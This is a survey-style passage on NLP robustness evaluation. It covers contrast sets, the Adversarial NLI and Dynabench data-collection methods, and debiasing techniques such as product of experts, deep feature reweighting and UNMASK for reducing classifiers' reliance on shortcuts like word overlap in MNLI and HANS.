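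Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a detailed computer grammar of English to alter sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, for example by making a sentence passive or changing its tense. They assumed that a pair becomes neutral when the premise is put in the future and the hypothesis in the past, as with "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano". A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI was right on 91% of pairs after both sentences were made passive, which keeps the label, but on only 5% after this change of tense.

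The second figure is less reliable than it looks. Three experts who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the labels that were supposed to stay the same but only 76% of those that were supposed to change. For instance, the automatic rule labels mismatched tenses "neutral", but "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". After training on similar edits, RoBERTa matched 99% of the automatic labels for the tense change. If about a quarter of those labels are doubtful, the model had probably learned the labelling rule itself.

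Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, generated new questions for DROP and two other datasets in four steps:

1. A language model breaks a question down into simple reasoning steps.
2. A program changes the steps, for instance by replacing "highest" with "lowest", turning a sum into a difference or deleting a step.
3. Another language model writes a question that fits the new steps.
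4. The program works out the answer. If the original question asked which of two things was larger, the answer to the reversed question is simply the other one.

This produced 61,231 new items for DROP. Crowd workers judged 85% of a sample to be valid, taking a median of 31 seconds per item. Most of the new items (56,205) turn a numerical question into a yes/no question, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Geva and colleagues left these out when they tested TASE, a RoBERTa-based model trained on DROP, because DROP has no yes/no questions. TASE's F1 score was 83.5 on the original items and 54.8 on the remaining new ones.

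Training TASE on items generated by a program's edits raised its score on the new items to 66.5. Its score on the contrast set by Gardner and colleagues, which experts edited, rose only from 60.4 to 61.1.

Large language models can write edits without such rules. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite SNLI hypotheses, producing 500 examples of each of the six possible label changes, which the researchers then checked by hand. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) instead used an algorithm to assemble contrast sets from existing multiple-choice questions, which avoids any bias a model might introduce by writing new text.

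Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* that edits can be valid without being difficult. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edits for DROP and for CondaQA, a dataset about negation, then asked 16 language processing researchers to compare these with the human-written versions. The participants often preferred the generated ones, which tended to be simpler and to follow the guidelines more closely.

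But the generated items were easier for most models tested. On DROP questions with an added reasoning step, the language model o3-mini got both the original and the edit right for 60% of the human-written pairs and 76% of the generated ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 34% and 60%. The models also ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA, so a generated test may not even be reliable for comparing models.

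### Scores of large language models

Gill and colleagues also tested two large language models on the DROP contrast set by Gardner and colleagues and on the human-written version of CondaQA. Each CondaQA question comes with four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, one in which the negation applies to something else, and one without the negation. A model has to answer correctly for all four to count as consistent.

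| | DROP, original items (F1) | DROP, consistency (%) | CondaQA, original items (%) | CondaQA, consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | not measured | 91.9 | 81.6 |
| o3-mini | 84.3 | 53.5 | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 48.5 |

On DROP, o3-mini was considerably more consistent than MTMSN was in 2020 (39.0%), although MTMSN was a specialised system trained on that dataset. On CondaQA, both language models were still far less consistent than people. Both date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

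Tests that only reword a question measure consistency, which differs from accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares language models' accuracy with how often they give the same answer to paraphrases of a question. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and some gave very stable answers that were mostly wrong.

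A newer contrast set, in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), was too easy for a strong language model, which matched every label. Its 416 items are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and test whether a classifier can distinguish misogynistic language from text that only mentions or condemns it. Simple classifiers scored between 68% and 93% and were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs. The researchers also treat the language model's agreement with their labels as evidence that the labels are correct, but it would not reveal mistakes they share with the model.

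## Adversarial NLI: examples written to fool the current best model

The experts who wrote contrast sets deliberately worked without a model, but for *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write NLI items that a strong model got wrong. They then trained a new model on the results and repeated the process. After three rounds, their dataset, ANLI, had about 169,000 items.

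### How a round works

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis to fit the label and immediately sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model picks the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones.
3. Once the model errs, the worker suggests a reason for the error. Two other people check the label, and a third settles disagreements. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm the error.
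4. The researchers build the development and test sets entirely from confirmed errors. The training set also includes hypotheses that the model got right. A new model trains on all the data so far, and the next round begins.

One passage in round 3 describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker, who had to write an entailment, wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labeled it "neutral".

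| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides |
| Model attacked | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
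| Apparent errors (% of hypotheses) | 29.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Confirmed errors (% of hypotheses) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The researchers used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, in an NLI format. In rounds 2 and 3, they trained several RoBERTa models with different seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

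The model became harder to fool after round 1. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text; on Wikipedia passages it fell to 6.9%. The checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3, so workers who seemed to have fooled the model had often written an example with a doubtful label.

### Scores at release

The table shows test accuracy in %. An asterisk marks the kind of model the writers attacked in that round. Guessing would score 33.3%.

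| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 91.0 |
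| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

BERT scores zero because the round 1 test deliberately contains only items that this model got wrong. The RoBERTa scores are above zero because each item had to fool only one of several models.

Adding the training data from round 2 or 3 raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test by about 25 points. But the round 2 data did not help on round 3, where the score fell from 22.0% to 20.4%. This is partly because the round 3 writers were looking for errors that remained after training on the round 2 data.

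### What a failure leaves unexplained

HANS tests whether models rely on word overlap, which its designers already suspected. ANLI's writers didn't need to suspect a particular weakness in advance, so they could find ones that no researcher had listed. However, an ANLI score is hard to interpret. A model that fails the non-entailed items in HANS probably relies on overlap, but a score of 44% on ANLI could have many causes.

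Nie and colleagues had an expert sort 500 development items from each round by the kinds of inference they require. Between rounds 1 and 3, the share that needs outside knowledge or additional facts rose from 53% to 63%, and the share that depends on word meanings rose from 13% to 27%. The share that involves numbers fell from 38% to 10% (the paper's text gives 17%, but only 10% fits the average it reports). Writers may have used numbers less because the models had improved, or because the new passages in round 3 contained fewer dates than Wikipedia does. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) later labelled all three development sets in more detail.

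Such labels describe what a reader needs to get the right answer, which may differ from what misled the model. The expert tagged the goose item as requiring facts and an understanding of what "its" refers to, while the writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement seem uncertain. A second version of the item without that word would help decide between these explanations, but ANLI has no such pairs.

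### Is the test fair to the attacked model?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their concerns is that this method rewards models for differing from the attacked model, even if they are no better.

Suppose the attacked model errs on 10% of all possible items, and the test is a sample of these errors. Model B errs on only 8% of all items, but the attacked model gets every one of these wrong too. B therefore fails 80% of the test and scores 20%. Model C errs on 20% of all items, independently of the attacked model, so it scores 80%. C looks far better although it makes two and a half times as many errors. In general, the expected score is

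1 − *P*(new model errs | attacked model errs),

which depends on how much the two models' errors coincide as well as on how many the new model makes.

Bowman and Dahl also point out that the test can omit skills the attacked model has already mastered, so a new model could lack them without losing points. The score also doesn't measure how often a model would err in use. As they note, one could build a test entirely from the errors of any imperfect model.

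Bowman and Dahl agree that ordinary benchmarks are flawed, but they would rather improve them directly. A good benchmark should cover the full range of language that the task involves, have reliable labels, detect real differences between models, and discourage harmful social biases. Detecting those differences takes more test items as models improve. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% can be detected with a few thousand items, while a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They would still allow adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool.

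The results on ANLI partly support the charge of unfairness. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3 and RoBERTa only 20.4%, although RoBERTa was about five points better on MNLI. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of models trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at about chance, RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa scored above it.

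But most of the difficulty is common to all these models. The attacked RoBERTa models gave the intended label for more than 80% of the hypotheses that workers wrote. If other models' errors were independent of RoBERTa's, the items RoBERTa got wrong would be no harder for them than the rest, and they would score well above chance.

Phang and colleagues had only two attacked models to study in ANLI, so they also ran a larger experiment with adversarial filtering, a related method that removes existing test items that simple classifiers can solve using a model's internal vectors. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. When they filtered MNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest ranked several places lower on data they had been used to filter. Stronger filters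 also left more items on which the original human labellers had disagreed. ANLI's checkers discard disputed items, which gives it some protection against this problem.

### The writers' own habits

People who write to fool a model can also develop habits that reveal the label. Nie and colleagues therefore reserved some writers for the test set, so that no model could learn their style in training. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set and 49.7% on the examples by reserved writers, a difference that Nie and colleagues call negligible.

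The gap between the whole test and the reserved writers' items is small, but it seems to come from the training data. Before training on any ANLI data, RoBERTa scored 32.8% on the whole test and 33.7% on the reserved writers' items, so these items were no harder to begin with. BERT shows the same pattern, with a gap of five points after training on ANLI and none before. Both models probably learned something about how particular people write. A RoBERTa model given no premises also still scored about 43% on round 3. On the other hand, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that most models lose much more of their accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI when all nouns are removed, which suggests that ANLI has fewer superficial cues.

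### Dynabench and the moving target

Nie and colleagues address such problems by adding more rounds of examples. If a new artefact lets models succeed for the wrong reason, writers in the next round can exploit it to fool them. A fixed test, by contrast, can quickly become outdated. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a commonsense test that fooled most models when it came out but was soon solved by BERT.

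*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website for this kind of continuous testing, where visitors try to fool a current model and other people check the results. It started with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The reported share of examples confirmed as model errors ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech. ANLI supplied nearly all of the 170,294 NLI examples but had a confirmed error rate of only 9.5%, so the two papers must have counted differently.

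Kiela and colleagues respond to several objections:

- **The test may fit one model too closely.** They began a fourth round of NLI data collection against two models with different architectures.
- **Models may forget old lessons as writers pursue new weaknesses.** Researchers should test on all earlier rounds and on good static tests as well.
- **Adversarial examples may be unnatural.** Researchers should combine them with ordinary data. In the sentiment task, asking workers to edit real reviews produced more varied sentences than asking them to write from scratch.
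- **It costs more.** A validated example cost about $1.00 for ANLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but a test that stays difficult for longer may be worth the extra money.

They concede that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet. They hope, but do not guarantee, that a varied group of good models will share enough weaknesses with future ones.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let the platform run submitted models itself and measure their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a framework for creating new tasks on the platform.

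### Does training on such data help elsewhere?

Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI data. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 42.0% on the adversarial examples from ANLI's round 3 and changed by at most half a point on the ordinary examples in SNLI and MNLI.

Adding ANLI to the training data improved results on other challenge sets unevenly. On the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms, but barely changed its scores on negation and word overlap. The gain in numerical reasoning may not reflect better arithmetic, since simple rules solve most of that test.

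*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment in which workers saw the same passages but were randomly assigned to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of the same number of ordinary questions, raised its scores on earlier adversarial tests by 6 to 9 points. But on 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than models trained on ordinary ones.

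The experiment also suggests that keeping only the questions that fooled BERT did more harm than asking people to write adversarial questions. On ordinary questions from the dataset that supplied the passages, RoBERTa got 51.0% exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 50.6% after training on a random sample of everything the same adversarial writers had produced, whether or not it had fooled BERT.

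One or two rounds of adversarial data collection may be too few to see the benefit. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI data collection on ten paragraphs, with two labels, entailed or not entailed. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, another wrote examples to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote examples to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test items on the same paragraphs without consulting a model.

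For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a few adversarial examples to be better value than many ordinary ones.

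The adversarial data also had fewer artefacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.7% on the data from the third group and 75.4% on the ordinary data. Always giving the more common label would score only about 55%, so some cues remained after 20 rounds. On HANS and MNLI, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. The models improved on new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs but showed no sign of better inference in general.

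### Scores in 2026

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored at about chance on ANLI, even with examples in the prompt. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that ANLI was the hardest of five NLI tests for Llama and Mistral models. The best of them, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, stayed below 70% on round 3.

Small fine-tuned models have improved on the later rounds. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on SNLI and then ANLI in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (September 2026). The model scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. This is slightly below the original RoBERTa result on round 1 and 8 to 11 points above it on rounds 2 and 3, which contain examples that annotators wrote to fool RoBERTa.

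Larger models do better without any fine-tuning, though the differences between them are considerable. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured these average accuracies over the three rounds:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned by Nie and colleagues | 56.1 |
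| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 |

Grok 4.7 was the only one that reasoned before answering, and its score comes from a subset of the items. Examples in the prompt can also help. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on round 3. Without examples, the models' F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples.

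All three 2026 studies used the original rounds, so ANLI is now the kind of fixed test it was meant to replace. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

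## Training a classifier not to use a shortcut

BERT easily learns to pass HANS if its training data include enough sentences like those in the test. Researchers have also tried to improve its performance on HANS using MNLI alone, by changing how the model learns from it. This is harder because only a few hundred of MNLI's 392,702 training examples contradict the rule that full word overlap means entailment. The methods must increase these examples' influence on the model or make the shortcut less useful to it.

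### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, pair the classifier with a second model that can use only the shortcut:

1. Train a simple model on the suspected cues alone, then freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, and rescale the products so that they sum to 1.
3. Calculate the loss from these combined probabilities, but update only the main model.
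4. At test time, discard the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

If *p* is the main model's probability for a label and *b* is the shortcut model's, the combined probability is proportional to *p* · *b*. This is called a product of experts.

For MNLI, the shortcut model is a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all the words in the hypothesis occur in the premise, the share of them that do, and two measures of how similar the remaining words are in meaning.

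Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. The combined probabilities are then simply those of the shortcut model. The error signal, meaning the size of the push on the main model's score for the correct label, is 1 minus the combined probability of that label:

| Shortcut model's probability for the correct label | Error signal, product of experts | Error signal, ordinary training |
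|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the cue is right) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (counterexample) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each counterexample now has nine times as much influence as an example on which the cue is right. If the cue is right on 900 of 1,000 examples, ordinary training produces a total push of 900 × 0.5 = 450 toward following the cue and 100 × 0.5 = 50 against it. With the product of experts, the totals are 900 × 0.1 = 90 and 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they cancel and training does not push the main model toward the cue.

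He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently developed the same idea in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* and worked out the extreme cases. The error signal is zero when the shortcut model is certain and right, and training proceeds as usual when the shortcut model gives every label the same probability.

When the signal is zero, the main model learns nothing from the example, even about the real task. Both groups give this as a reason why debiased models tend to do slightly worse on ordinary tests. These models also lose the benefit of the cues, which still work on those tests.

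The method assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added artificial cues to MNLI. One token usually indicated the correct label, and a second token showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it one third. The main model had learned to cancel out the shortcut model's errors and continued to do so after the shortcut model was removed.

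To avoid this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the shortcut model on each example. This worked on the artificial data, but the main model can set the weight to zero and learn the cue.

### Where the gain on HANS came from

Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the shortcut model's probability for the correct label. The table shows BERT's accuracy in %, averaged over eight runs:

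| Training | MNLI | HANS overall | Overlap items, entailed | Overlap items, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 96.3 | 49.0 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 53.7 | 81.3 |
| Product with learned weight | 84.3 | 64.0 | 95.6 | 55.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 77.4 |

Training BERT with a product of experts raised its accuracy on non-entailed overlap items by 32 points but lowered it on entailed ones by 43. Accuracy across both kinds fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. BERT answered "entailment" less often when the words matched, but it did not get better at distinguishing entailed items from non-entailed ones.

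Accuracy on the other two parts of HANS rose even with the losses on entailed items included. It went from 53.7% to 66.2% where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and from 60.8% to 70.1% where it is a complete clause or other grammatical unit of the premise.

Reweighting gave the best overall score on HANS, but it helps little when the examples get nearly equal weights. This happened with one artificial dataset, in which the cue ruled out one of the three labels but did not distinguish between the other two. The shortcut model therefore gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. On data with a randomised cue, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

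### Debiasing without a named cue

Methods that use a hand-designed shortcut model work only if someone has already identified the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak model instead, which tends to pick up easy cues by itself. The paper reports large gains on the non-entailed HANS items and a small drop in accuracy on MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss back into training recovers some of the MNLI accuracy but reduces the gain on HANS.

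*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes an even simpler procedure, which trains one model normally and then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. These errors should include many counterexamples, but they can also include mislabeled examples, and the added weight would push the second model to learn the wrong labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found that this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0.

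If the cue is known, one can instead divide the data into groups by label and by whether the cue is present, as Sagawa and colleagues did with MNLI and negation words. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

min over groups *g* of *P*(prediction = label | *g*).

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, by repeatedly shifting weight toward the groups with the highest current loss. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out that the method requires a group label for every training example and that the model can overfit the small groups.

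Worst-group accuracy is also imprecise when the group is small. In MNLI's development set, the hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 items. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments with RoBERTa, three debiasing methods had the same average worst-group accuracy, 77.01%, which corresponds to 67 of those 87 items.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned what it needs for the real task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of which had a matching background. A network trained on these pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. This rose to 93.7% when the same kinds of birds were shown against plain grey, almost as high as after training on balanced data. The network had learned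 to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained encoder unchanged and retrains only the last layer, on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Retraining takes minutes, and on several standard tests DFR matched or beat methods that retrain the whole network.

Retraining only the last layer can work only if the relevant information reaches that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard this information in earlier layers, and they improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. The same problem could affect HANS, where the features reaching the last layer would need to encode who did what to whom.

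Two studies of DFR on MNLI found different effects on HANS. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, DFR lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points and did not improve it on HANS. But *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* reports a gain of about 10 points on HANS. The studies may have defined the groups differently.

The second study compares several methods, using BERT-base and five runs of each. The stress tests are those by Naik and colleagues (accuracy in %):

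| Method | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| DFR | 84.4 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

The four older methods raised BERT's scores on HANS by 7 to 10 points, but its scores on the stress tests stayed within a point of those from ordinary training. The methods evidently made BERT less reliant on word overlap but not more robust in general.

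InterpoLL, the study's own method, did better on both. It first uses a very small BERT to sort the training data into examples that this model gets right (majority) and wrong (minority). During training, it replaces the vector of each majority example *x*ᵢ with a mixture

*z*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*f*(*x*ᵢ) + λ*f*(*x*ⱼ),

where *f* is the encoder, *x*ⱼ is a random minority example with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixture keeps the label but weakens the cue.

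Some of the study's other results are odd enough to warrant caution. Changing 5% of the training labels at random reportedly cut ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%, a far larger drop than so little noise should cause. An independent replication would make the lead on HANS more convincing.

### Letting a language model find the cues

UNMASK, the method by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the whole process from finding cues to removing their influence:

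1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches of MNLI examples without their labels and suggests patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that checks whether a sentence pair has it. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Filter.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules and returns faulty ones for correction. After merging near-duplicates, 172 remained. Statistical tests keep a rule only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The ten best go on to the next step.
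3. **Test the classifier.** GPT-4o edits the cue out of sentence pairs. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
4. **Debias.** The confirmed rules divide the training data into groups by label and presence of the cue. They can also serve as the features of a shortcut-only model.

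The third step is the test by which BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Five of the ten illustrate the range:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
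| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last cue had nearly as large an effect as negation words, but the researchers had only 27 different sentence pairs to test it. They estimated that a test of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore this cue.

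The rules also cover less than their descriptions suggest. One hypothesis included the claim that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form", and the edit passed because the rule's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". This edit might barely change the output of a classifier that relies on negation in general, so the test can underestimate a cue's effect as well as overestimate it.

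A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 NLI pairs.

For debiasing on MNLI, a product of experts based on these rules was among the better methods. BERT's accuracy, in %, averaged over three runs, was:

| Test | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| HANS overall | 52.4 | 63.8 |
| Not entailed: overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 |
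| Not entailed: subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Not entailed: constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 |

On the non-entailed overlap items, the three debiased runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, all well above the average for ordinary training. Judging from the overall scores, accuracy on entailed items fell only from about 99% to 95%, so the debiased BERT did not switch to labeling every pair with matching words as non-entailed.

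However, the debiased model's 63.8% on HANS is close to the 62.4% that Clark and colleagues measured for BERT without debiasing, and below the 69.0% that Bhargava and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning with their own program. Differences in training set-up can therefore matter as much as the debiasing method. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 3.5 points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from targeting word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the experiment with a shortcut model that used only ten single words with a high PMI. Such a model cannot compare the two sentences, yet BERT's accuracy rose to 60.5% on HANS overall and 40.1% on the non-entailed overlap items. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on identifying the right shortcut.

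### Toxic comments and film reviews

The methods ranked differently on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on it often treat mentions of certain demographic groups as signs of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities.

DFR with UNMASK's rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Both results are slightly better than the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached using BERT and hand-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell by less than two points. The product of experts, which did better than DFR on HANS, reached only 66.0% with BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer is enough here because the encoder already separates toxic comments from others well, whereas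 MNLI's cues are spread over three labels.

Without any demographic labels, the rules covered six of the eight identities, missing only "male" and "female". But the cue with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier probably should not ignore them.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried debiasing on film reviews even though the test had confirmed none of the cues there. DFR left BERT's accuracy on IMDb almost unchanged (92.1% before, 91.9% after) but lowered it on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. They also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing the reward models used to train chatbots. They found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with preferred answers in its safety section.

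### Switching to another shortcut

Making one cue useless does not guarantee that a model will learn the intended task, because the training data may contain other cues. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six small datasets to study this. Each had a real task and two artificial cues, and the debiasing targeted only the first cue.

In one dataset, the model had to recognise synonyms and antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The targeted cue was the word "like" or "love" in place of "hate", and the hidden cue was whether the two sentences began with the same phrase.

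The researchers measured how often BERT's answer agreed with each cue on data where neither cue predicted the label. A value of 0.5 means that the cue had no influence, and 1 means that BERT always followed it. The arrows show the change from ordinary training to a product of experts:

| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater? | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
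| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

In all four tasks, debiasing eliminated the influence of the targeted cue, but BERT relied more on the hidden cue. On two tasks it followed the hidden cue completely. Testing only for the targeted cue would have made the method look successful.

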